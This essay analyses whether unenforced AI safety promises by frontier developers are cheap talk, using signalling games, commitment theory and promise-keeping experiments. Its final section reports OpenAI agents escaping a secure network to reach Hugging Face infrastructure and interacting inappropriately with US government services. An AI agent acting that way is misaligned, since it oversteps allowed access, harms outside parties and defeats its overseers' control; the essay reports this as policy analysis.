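# Are Unenforced AI Safety Promises Cheap Talk? Signals, Commitment and the Cost of Breaking Them

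## What the critique claims, and which promises it is about

Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have publicly promised to test new models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They have also promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a specified level of danger, and some have promised to stop training or releasing models until those safeguards exist. The promises were voluntary, and no contract or statute made them enforceable at the time.

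The cheap-talk critique holds that unenforced AI safety promises are worth very little. If a company loses nothing by breaking a promise, a company that plans to break it will make it as readily as one that plans to keep it. The promise then doesn't help outsiders tell the two apart, and it doesn't constrain what the company does. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It means a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, that binds no one and that no third party can verify. An example is a job applicant telling an interviewer that he works hard.

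Critics have tended to use plainer words. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a 2024 newsletter item from the Center for AI Safety, called the companies' policies unenforceable and said companies can violate them "without serious repercussions". It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, who had argued in The Economist that nobody should trust AI companies to govern themselves. Brandie Nonnecke, founding director of a policy lab at UC Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help write the test on which others would grade them. Luise Freese (2026) pointed out in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism* that the same company sets the danger threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, bears the losses from stopping and decides what happens next. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling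 Policy v3* that some outsiders now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless.

Part of the critique has support inside the industry. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that only law could secure wide compliance.

### The promises in date order

- July 2023: the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. As Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, summarised them, the companies would red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous flaws), protect the models from theft and publish more about what the models can do; the number of signatories later rose to 15, by the count in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).
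- 2023 and 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI, and then Google DeepMind, published the first safety frameworks, in the order that The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) gives. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does at set danger levels, and Anthropic's early versions included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, recount.
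- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below them.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, as Isobel Anderson Morris, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, reported, and at the end of the month six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.
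- 30 November 2026: Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). On the same day OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

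These promises differ in how much they require. The 2023 commitments required companies to test their models, but Ee and O'Brien noticed that the text contained no explicit rule for how the results would affect a release. A company could therefore release a model despite alarming results and still keep its word. The frameworks closed that gap, at least on paper, with if-then commitments, under which named safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a named capability. A pause commitment requires even more, because a developer that keeps it gives up time and revenue while its rivals continue.

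People also object that these promises are too small, which is a separate complaint. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. His objection would stand even if Anthropic kept the promise in full. The cheap-talk critique is about whether anyone should believe a promise, whatever its size, and whether the company will keep it under pressure.

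### Two meanings of "credible"

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that the promiser will follow through. They may believe this because they have learned something about the promiser's character, or because they have seen that the promiser will lose out by breaking its word. The word "credible" covers both reasons, and much of the argument about AI promises switches between them.

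The first issue is a developer's character, because outsiders cannot see whether it would hold back a lucrative model if doing so meant a serious loss. Game theorists call a hidden trait like this the developer's type. A used-car buyer has the same difficulty, since the seller knows how the engine has been treated and the buyer doesn't. The seller's assurance that the car runs beautifully doesn't help, because every seller says that. A one-year guarantee helps somewhat, because the seller of a bad car expects to pay for repairs and the seller of a good car doesn't. The guarantee is a costly signal, which is an act or statement that costs the wrong type more than the right one. The informational question about a safety promise is therefore whether making it would cost a reckless developer more than a careful one.

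Incentives can make a promise credible even if the person making it is dishonest. Someone who pawns a watch has a reason to repay the loan because that is the only way to get the watch back, so the pawnbroker doesn't need to trust them. In the strict sense, a credible commitment is a promise that the promiser will still find it best to keep when the time comes, and others must be able to see this. For a safety promise, the question is then whether making it changes what the developer will later want to do.

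A developer can pass either test and fail the other. One that cares enough about safety will hold back a dangerous model without having promised anything. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that it may be a mistake to ask how to make commitments credible, and that it could be more useful to ask how outsiders can judge trustworthiness apart from explicit commitments. The reasoning is that everyone wants the benefits of making a commitment without having to follow through. This is a fair point about what promises reveal about a developer, but it is less useful to a government that already doubts a developer's character and needs the developer to behave well regardless.

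### A promise as a three-step game

The problem with safety promises is largely timing. A developer makes a promise, later learns what it would have to give up to keep it, and then decides whether to do so. A small game with made-up numbers shows why this matters.

1. The developer either promises to hold back any model that fails a danger test until safeguards are ready, or says nothing. Promising earns it 2 points of goodwill at once, in the form of friendlier officials and easier recruiting.
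2. A model fails the test, and the developer learns the cost of holding it back: 1 point if the market is quiet, 10 points if a rival is close behind. Each is equally likely.
3. The developer holds the model back or releases it.

A careful developer values having held back a dangerous model at 12 points, while a careless developer values it at 3. Releasing the model earns either developer 0, minus any penalty for breaking a promise. Suppose for now that the penalty is zero.

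We solve such a game by starting with the last decision. With a rival close behind, the careless developer gets 3 − 10 = −7 from holding back and 0 from releasing, so it releases. In a quiet market it gets 3 − 1 = 2 from holding back, so it holds back. The careful developer gets 11 or 2 from holding back, so it holds back in both cases. Having made a promise at step 1 changes none of these choices, because the developer already has the goodwill from it and keeps that goodwill whether it holds back or releases.

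In step 1, promising brings 2 points and takes nothing away, so both types promise. An outsider who gave even odds that the developer was careful should still give even odds after hearing the promise. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which all types send the same signal, so outsiders learn nothing from it. The full cheap-talk critique is that the promise gives outsiders no information and doesn't change what the developer does.

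In the game, both types of developer hold back when markets are quiet, so a record of kept promises from quiet years alone doesn't show an outsider whether a developer is careless. Freese similarly wrote that voluntary restraint may work well as long as safety and commercial interests agree.

Suppose next that a developer loses 8 points for breaking its promise. A careless developer that has promised and finds a rival close behind now gets −7 from holding back and −8 from releasing, so it holds back. For this to happen, the penalty has to exceed the points the developer loses by holding back minus the value it places on holding back, which here is 10 − 3 = 7.

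But the careless developer can anticipate this. If it stays silent, it expects 1 point on average (2 in a quiet market, 0 in a race). If it promises, it gets 2 for the goodwill plus an average of −2.5 (2 in a quiet market, −7 in a race), for a total of −0.5. So it stays silent, while the careful developer promises and expects 8.5 instead of 6.5. The promise now reveals which type of developer made it, an outcome called a separating equilibrium. It hasn't changed how either developer behaves, because the careful one would have held back anyway. Even a penalty of 5, which is too small to make the careless developer keep a promise, would be enough to stop it from making one.

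If the goodwill rises to 5 points, with the penalty at 8, the result changes again. The careless developer expects 2.5 points from promising and 1 from staying silent, so it promises, and then holds back even in a close race.

| Penalty for breach | Goodwill for promising | Who promises | Careless developer in a close race | What outsiders learn about type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Both types | Releases | Nothing |
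| 8 | 2 | Only the careful type | Releases, having promised nothing | Everything |
| 8 | 5 | Both types | Holds back | Nothing |

A promise can therefore help outsiders tell developers apart, restrain developers' behavior, or do only one of these. Someone who objects that "every company signs these things" has a point that signing reveals little about a company, but the promise may still restrain companies if breaking it carries a real penalty.

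*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a more elaborate model of this kind. Players in an AI race can give up a small part of their payoff to agree beforehand to play safe in every round. The agreement holds only if all parties accept it, and players who then play unsafe may face sanctions. One strategy is to sign and then play unsafe, exploiting players who play safe only under an agreement. This is close to what the careless developer does when the penalty is zero.

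Critics and defenders of voluntary promises disagree mainly about whether the penalty for breaking them really is zero. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford writes that companies can withdraw whenever they like and face little immediate consequence, but that a public promise also creates reputational stakes that they take seriously, as long as governments and the public keep watching.

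### What a promise needs in order to bind

A penalty can change the choice at step 3 only if five conditions hold. US officials use a similar list when they negotiate with companies over foreign investment. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official says such agreements are legally required to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

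1. The promise is clear enough that people can agree on what would break it. After the September 2026 pledges, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* drew attention to the fact that no company had named a model that would arrive later as a result. Anthropic's six-week delay answers that objection for one company and one model. OpenAI's November statement is much harder to test, since its leaders did not say where the first limit on superintelligence should lie, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

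2. Outsiders can see a breach. Much of what developers promise concerns training runs and internal tests that nobody outside the building observes. Amodei defended embedded evaluators on this ground, and by November, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported, Anthropic had begun working with them. Rivals have the same difficulty as the public: OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit reported.

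3. Someone is able and willing to punish. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, faulted the White House accord for setting out no consequences for breaches, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Punishment need not come from the text of a promise, though. A reader who replied to the Center for AI Safety newsletter, and who had worked on voluntary commitments in other industries, listed several other sources: the distrust of employees and regulators, claims of deceptive advertising, and claims by shareholders if the company is publicly traded. Wildeford adds negligence suits, in which courts often judge a company's care by what others in its industry do.

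4. The punishment outweighs the gain from breaking the promise. This is harder than it looks, because the gain can grow after the developer has made the promise. If the cost of holding back in the game rises from 10 points to 20, the penalty that used to bind the careless developer falls far short, and only one above 17 will do. The editorial writers behind Financial Express' *AI’s safety reckoning* (2026) doubted that any voluntary arrangement could meet this condition, given how much of the companies' valuations and investment depends on staying ahead.

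5. The promiser cannot simply rewrite the promise. A developer that may change the text between step 2 and step 3 never has to break it, and so never pays the penalty, however large. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in July 2026 that the largest of them had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026); Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause that February, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

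## When words that cost nothing still inform

A statement can be informative even if making it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think that people who deny this misunderstand the word "cheap", which refers only to the lack of a direct effect. Listeners still act on what they hear, and their actions affect the speaker. If misleading them would hurt the speaker too, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

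Farrell and Rabin's example is a job applicant called Sally. A company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to match each to the right person. Sally knows her ability and the company doesn't. If she is able, she gets 2 points from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, which would bore her. If she is less able, she gets 0 from the demanding job, which would overwhelm her, and 1 from the undemanding one. So she tells the company which she is, and it can believe her, because lying would get her the job she likes less. But suppose the demanding job pays so well that a less able Sally would also get 2 points from it. Then she claims to be able either way, and the company learns nothing.

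The cheap-talk critique puts safety statements in the second case, where everyone makes the same claim. But many conflicts of interest are milder. For example, a developer and the public may agree that a more dangerous model calls for a stronger response, and disagree only about how strong it should be. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a speaker can credibly say in that situation.

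### How much a biased speaker can say

Suppose a model's danger is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer has tested the model and knows t. The public doesn't know t, but it chooses how strongly to respond, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants its response to equal t. The developer wants the response to be lower by b, at t − b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wants.

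The developer can't credibly report the exact number. If b is 0.1 and the public takes reports at face value, a developer whose model has a danger of 0.7 will report 0.6. If the public corrects for this by adding 0.1 to every report, the developer will report 0.5. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes the same habit in economic advisers: someone who always wants lower interest rates will say that inflation isn't a problem rather than admit that preference.

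A coarser language can work, though. If the developer can say only "the danger is low" or "the danger is high", we need to find the level of danger, c, that separates the two.

1. When the public hears "low", it knows that t lies between 0 and c, so its best response is the midpoint, c/2. When it hears "high", its best response is (1 + c)/2.
2. A developer whose danger is exactly c must be indifferent between the two statements, since otherwise developers near the line would switch. Its ideal response, c − b, must then lie halfway between the two responses, which gives c − b = 1/4 + c/2.
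3. Solving this gives c = 1/2 + 2b.

The dividing point has to be below 1, or no developer would ever say "high". So b must be below 1/4. With a larger bias, nothing the developer says about danger can inform the public in this model.

With b = 0.1 the dividing point is 0.7, and the public responds with 0.35 to "low" and 0.85 to "high". A developer at 0.7 would like a response of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. A developer at 0.75 would like 0.65. It would prefer to understate the danger slightly, but saying "low" would bring the response down to 0.35, which is further from 0.65 than 0.85 is, so it admits that the danger is high.

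Compared with the public learning nothing, this lowers the public's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the developer's from 0.093 to 0.041.

The public learns more precisely how dangerous a model is when the developer says "high" than when it says "low", because "high" covers 30% of the scale and "low" covers 70%. The public knows that the developer leans towards reassurance, so it has to allow for some fairly dangerous models among those the developer calls low-risk. With a smaller bias, the developer can use more statements, though those about safer models still cover wider ranges. At b = 0.05 it can use three, which cover the ranges from 0 to 0.53, from 0.53 to 0.87 and from 0.87 to 1.

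This result applies to real developers only if they, like the developer in the model, can find the public's response too weak, perhaps because a disaster would ruin them too. If a developer always wants the weakest possible response, its words carry no information, just as Sally's don't when she is less able but wants the better-paid job.

The public also has to know b, and much of outsiders' uncertainty about AI developers concerns the size of this bias. If the public assumes b = 0.1 but the developer's true bias is 0.3, the developer will say "low" for any danger up to 0.9. The average danger when it says "low" will be 0.45, but the public will respond as if it were 0.35.

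Another difficulty is that ignoring all talk is always a stable outcome. If the public disregards whatever developers say, developers have no reason to choose their words carefully, so the public is right to disregard them. Game theorists call this babbling. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd between people who share a language and have matching interests, since people normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Babbling is easier to imagine where interests conflict, as they do here. Treating all company statements as worthless could help make them uninformative.

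### Two tests for a promise

The developer already knows the danger level, while a promise is about what the developer will do later. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker wants to follow through once listeners believe it.

Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and Susan tells him which restaurant she is going to. Her statement passes both tests, because she wants him to believe it only if she is really going there, and once he believes it she has good reason to go. Farrell and Rabin contrast this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their version, two partners get 7 points each if both work hard, and one who slacks while the other works hard gets 8. A promise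 from Susan to work hard fails both tests, because she wants Roberto to believe it whether or not she means it, and his believing it gives her no reason to keep it.

Anthropic's promise of a 14-day wait isn't self-signalling either, because a company that planned to use its new model for research from the first day would still want people to believe it would wait, to gain the same goodwill. Nor is it self-committing on its own, because two extra weeks of faster research are worth having whether or not anyone believes the promise. It could become self-committing if believing it led rivals to wait too, and if Anthropic preferred waiting together to racing. But an objection from the game theorist Robert Aumann would still apply, because a company that planned to defect would also want its rivals to believe its promise.

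Unenforced statements are more informative when they concern practical details. Suppose a developer wants a government institute to test its model and says the model will be ready on 1 March. The developer doesn't want the testers to arrive before the model is ready, and once they have set the week aside, it has a reason to meet the date. Developers can settle dates, file formats and emergency contacts by talk alone.

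Cheap talk can also inform people who are bargaining against each other. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower than other items, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Any seller can list at a round number, but only a seller in a hurry is glad to look like one and accept the lower offers. A patient seller would rather not, so buyers can infer from a round price that the seller is probably in a hurry.

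### Several audiences at once

A round price informs because it both helps and hurts the seller. A safety statement can inform for the same reason when several audiences hear it. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make a speaker honest, but can also silence a speaker who would have been honest in private.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a developer's new model is either powerful, and therefore dangerous, or ordinary. If investors believe it is powerful, they put in more money. That money is worth 6 points to a developer with a powerful model and 2 points to a developer with an ordinary one, who can do less with it. If regulators believe the model is powerful, they impose restrictions that reduce either developer's payoff by 4 points.

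Both developers would call their model powerful if they spoke only to investors and ordinary if they spoke only to regulators, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, the developer with the powerful model gains 6 − 4 = 2 points by calling it powerful, while the other would lose 2 points by making the same claim. Both audiences can therefore believe the claim, because only the developer with the powerful model makes it.

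Suppose a developer discovers a flaw in its safeguards. Telling the regulator would bring technical help worth 3 points, while a false alarm would bring only an investigation, so the regulator can trust a private report. If the developer has to report publicly, investors and potential recruits will also hear about the flaw. The developer would lose 5 points by driving some of them away, which is more than the help is worth, so it keeps quiet. A confidential reporting line would therefore get more information from this developer than a duty to disclose flaws publicly.

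A promise to pause divides the audiences in a similar way. Recruits who worry about AI want to hear that the company would stop, and investors want to hear that it will stay ahead. If investors take the promise seriously, funding may become more expensive for the company, which discourages companies that want the money to race and don't intend to stop from making the promise. This deterrent disappears if the company can tell investors privately that the promise will never matter. It also weakens if the wording is vague enough for each audience to interpret it as they like, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* lists among the hazards of public signals.

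### Facts that outsiders can check

Test results differ from promises because an outsider can in principle verify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to Grossman and Milgrom, who each assumed in 1981 that a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the speaker can say anything.

Suppose ten developers have each run the same danger test, and their models' scores range from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous), with one developer at each score. Each can publish its score or stay silent. If all of them are silent, the public assumes the average, 5.5, for every model. The developers with scores of 1 to 5 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the silent is now 8, so the developers at 6 and 7 publish too. That raises the average to 9, so the developer at 8 publishes, and then the one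 at 9. Only the developer with a score of 10 has nothing to gain from publishing, and everyone can work out its score from its silence.

So outsiders don't always need a law to learn bad news about a company. But the argument depends on the public knowing that the developer has a result, because a silent developer may never have run the test. It also assumes that developers have no innocent reason for silence, but some reasons are legitimate. For example, a detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons could itself help someone build one.

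A promise to run a named test by a named date is useful even if nobody can enforce it. If the date passes and the developer has published nothing, it has either broken its promise or got a result it would rather not show. Vaguer promises allow selective reporting. *Beneficence Signaling* describes companies that advertise a good score on one measure and leave out poor scores on related ones, a practice so common that people rarely call it deceptive. A developer can do this only if it hasn't said beforehand which measures it will report.

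### People who keep promises that nobody enforces

The games so far assume that speakers lie whenever it benefits them. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than the theory suggests, and experiments on promises support this.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to play a one-time, anonymous game. Player A could opt out, in which case both got $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die to decide whether A got $12 or nothing. A got nothing only if the die came up 1. A player A who got nothing couldn't tell whether B had rolled the die. In some sessions, B could first send A a nonbinding written message.

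Without messages, 20 of 45 B players (44%) chose to roll, compared with 28 of 42 (67%) with messages. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payment for opting out to $7, the share who rolled was 25% without messages and 49% with them. Messages made no significant difference when they were written by A, who stood to lose, instead of B, who had to act.

The messages also carried information. Across the two versions, 79% of the B players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who sent no promise. Some of that gap may exist because people who already meant to roll were more likely to promise it. Either way, the promise was useful to an A player deciding whether to trust. The comparison between sessions with and without messages is better evidence of whether promising changed behaviour.

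Charness and Dufwenberg argue that people will give up $4 to keep an unenforceable promise to a stranger because they feel guilty about letting others down. A roll is worth $10 to A on average. If B thinks that A expects a roll with probability p, refusing lets A down by 10p dollars, and B feels guilt equal to that amount times a personal sensitivity g. B rolls if 10gp is greater than 4. With g = 0.6, a B who thinks that A puts the chance at 50% feels $3 of guilt and takes the money. If a promise leads B to think that A puts the chance at 80%, the guilt rises to $4.80 and B rolls. For such a person, a promise is self-committing after all, because other people's belief in it is a reason to keep it.

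Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, suspected that people care about their own word and not just about other people's expectations. He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs, picked one of each pair at random to make the same choice about the die, and gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The partners didn't know, so they expected as much as before. Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time with their original partner, but 54% of the time with a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else. Their estimates of what the partner expected weren't significantly different in the two cases.

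Later work complicates both accounts. In Charness and Dufwenberg's *Broken Promises* (2008), players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and behaviour was much the same as when nobody could send messages. The results mainly favoured guilt over a dislike of lying. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports rerunning the 2006 experiment under a double-blind procedure, which hid individual choices from the experimenters as well, and finding statistically indistinguishable results. So the promise-keepers don't seem to have been trying to impress anyone watching.

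It is much less clear that companies behave like this. These experiments tested individuals with about $4 or €4 at stake, and roughly a quarter of Vanberg's deciders still broke a promise to the person they were paired with. In the three-step game, guilt would act as a penalty for breaking a promise, but there is no reason to expect it to grow with the cost of holding a model back, which could be billions of dollars for a frontier developer.

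Vanberg's switch also closely resembles what can happen in a company, where one executive makes a promise and another may have to decide, years later, whether to keep it. His deciders were no more likely to roll when someone else had made their partner a promise. If managers are like them, a safety promise has much less influence once the people who made it leave. And when many companies sign the same text, as they did in Seoul, their promise is more like the ready-made one that had no effect than like a message in somebody's own words. The strongest case for applying the experimental result to companies is a chief executive who wrote the promise himself and still runs the company, as Dario Amodei did at Anthropic in November 2026, though even he has to consider investors, a board and rivals.

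*Beneficence Signaling* argues that a company's ethical principles can be useless as a signal of what it will do even when the people who wrote them are sincere, because the company's behavior depends on incentives the writers may not control. On this account, a signal's meaning depends on how people use it and what tends to follow. If one shop sells 2 kg of rice in a sack labeled 5 kg, its customers stop trusting the shop but still trust kilograms. If most shops do it, the label stops meaning anything. Vague units are the easiest to abuse, because a seller can gradually shrink a "bushel" without anyone being sure it has cheated.

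Promises of "appropriate" safeguards can come to mean less in the same way. They are also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. If officials reward companies for publishing safety promises, companies will publish more of them whether or not they mean to act differently. An outsider judging a new promise to pause therefore needs to know what happened to earlier promises in similar words, including the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

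## Which parts of a safety promise cost something

A developer that has already given something up for safety is easier to believe than one that has only made a promise. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when such a sacrifice is informative, using education as his example. Suppose a degree teaches nothing useful for work but is easier for able people to earn. An employer can still learn something about an applicant's ability from the degree, as long as less able people decide that a better job isn't worth the effort of earning it.

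A sincere developer, as defined here, would keep its safety promises even at real cost to itself. A signal meets Spence's condition if it costs a sincere developer no more than the benefit of being believed, and costs an insincere developer more than that benefit.

Suppose one developer is sincere about safety and another is not, and either would gain 10 points from being believed, through friendlier regulators and easier recruiting. Each loses 1 point by publishing a safety policy. If outsiders trusted every developer with a policy, both would publish one and gain 9 points overall, so a policy is no reason to trust either. Holding back a finished model means losing sales. The sincere developer values the extra time for testing, so its net loss is 6 points, while the insincere developer cares only about sales and loses 14. If outsiders trusted developers that held back, the sincere one would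 gain 10 − 6 = 4 points by doing so and the insincere one would lose 4, so only the sincere one would hold back.

A high cost doesn't by itself show outsiders which developer is sincere. If holding back a model cost each developer 9 points, both would do it, and outsiders would learn nothing. A larger reward can have the same effect. If governments started favouring cautious companies for contracts, and being believed became worth 15 points, the insincere developer would gain 1 point by holding back. Developers would then hold back more models, which may be what the governments wanted, but outsiders could no longer tell who was sincere.

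An insincere developer may also have its own reasons to hold a model back. If releasing the model would probably lead to lawsuits that lose the developer 5 points, it loses only 14 − 5 = 9 points by holding the model back, so it does so too.

Outsiders can rarely be sure of a company's motives, so they have to estimate how often an insincere developer would act as a sincere one would. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a developer is sincere and thinks a sincere developer would certainly hold the model back. Seeing the model held back should raise the observer's probability that the developer is sincere to 91% if one in ten insincere developers would also hold it back, but only to 56% if eight in ten would.

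### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek (2020) sorts costs by when the sender pays them and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. Most of his examples are about states that threaten war or promise to defend an ally.

- **Tying hands:** the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender has already paid and can't get the money back, whatever it does.
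- **Installment costs:** the sender will pay later whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a military base in an ally's country.
- **Reducible costs:** the sender has already paid, but recovers some of the cost by keeping its word. Bomb shelters are an example, because they make a threatened war less costly for the country that built them.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this list to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and work on models whose reasoning people can inspect more easily as a reducible cost. The brief's summary defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down, but that describes only tying hands. A sender bears a sunk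 cost even if it keeps its word.

Publishing a danger threshold as part of a safety promise ties the developer's hands. Publication costs almost nothing, and the developer is worse off only if it ignores the threshold and someone punishes it for doing so.

Security spending is mostly a sunk cost. It is weak evidence of sincerity, because even a developer that cares only about profit wants to stop rivals from stealing its models. Spending more than the company needs to protect its own property would be stronger evidence, but outsiders would struggle to tell how much it needs.

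Salaries for testing staff are an installment cost. Quek distinguishes installments that the sender can't escape from those it can stop paying. Salaries are the second kind, since a company can announce a large testing team and cut it a year later. Withholding a release works in much the same way, because the developer loses sales for as long as it waits but can end the loss at any time by releasing the model.

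Safeguards that a developer builds before it needs them are a reducible cost. In the three-step game, the careless developer valued holding back at 3 points but lost 10 by doing so in a close race. If it had already built most of the safeguards, the delay would be shorter and it might lose only 2 points. It would then hold back even with no penalty for breaking its promise. A developer that never intends to install safeguards also has less reason to pay for them early, so early spending can be evidence that a developer does intend to install them.

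### Do people believe costly signals?

In 2017, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults to test how people respond to the four kinds of cost. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. The text described one kind of cost and set it at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

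| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it by following through. With the other three kinds of cost, the threat was on average slightly less believable at a cost of 2 than at 0, though these differences could easily be chance. Quek sees this as support for an older conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve.

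High installment costs did not clearly work better than costless threats either, perhaps because people discount costs the sender will bear only later. Promises to fund safety teams may be unconvincing for the same reason.

The ratings at cost 0 ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 even though the threat was equally free in each case, so the wording must have affected people. Comparing figures within a row is therefore safer than comparing them between rows. Participants also knew exactly what the signal had cost, while people who watch AI companies usually have only the company's word for it.

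### Anthropic's withheld models

Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. The CSET brief counted this as an installment cost, because Anthropic accepted that it might lose future revenue. The brief interpreted the delay as an attempt to avoid the rushed corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off, and to encourage better norms in the industry. The brief, co-written by Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, compared the delay with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. Writing a system card takes staff time, but it costs a company far less than giving up a head start.

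Government pressure can't explain much of the delay, since few officials were paying attention to chatbots in 2022. Fear of lawsuits is a more likely explanation. So is a shortage of computing power, because a young company might have struggled to serve millions of users. It is also easy to exaggerate the sacrifice in hindsight. Spence's condition depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose when it decided to wait, and hardly anyone then knew how popular chatbots would become. An insincere company that expected a small market might have waited too. Even so, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than a published policy, because Anthropic gave up a chance to be first under little outside pressure to wait.

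On 7 April 2026, Anthropic again held back a model. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, published at the University of Maryland, the company issued a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public, because it had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. It gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defences before similar abilities spread.

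Anthropic gave up revenue from general sales, but it kept the chance to work with large partners and gained a lot of attention. An insincere company might have made the same choice, because a release followed by a major cyberattack could have brought lawsuits and government intervention, and wide access would have helped rivals study the model.

A computing shortage is another possible motive. OpenAI's chief revenue officer claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by failing to acquire enough computing power, according to CNBC reporting relayed by the newsletter Universe of AI. If so, Anthropic may not have been able to serve the model widely, and would have lost less by restricting it. But an OpenAI executive had an obvious interest in saying this.

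The choice of partners is one way to test the explanation. A company that was only short of computing power would sell access to whoever paid most, while one worried about hacking would favour organisations that maintain widely used software, even if others offered more. Project Glasswing's stated purpose fits the second pattern, though some of the organisations with the most software to defend are also valuable customers.

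### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed a series of failures. S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that during internal experiments, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a secure network and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had interacted inappropriately with US government services. Some of these interactions involved data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

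In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it studied the model's behaviour and tested its safeguards through smaller-scale training and evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework.

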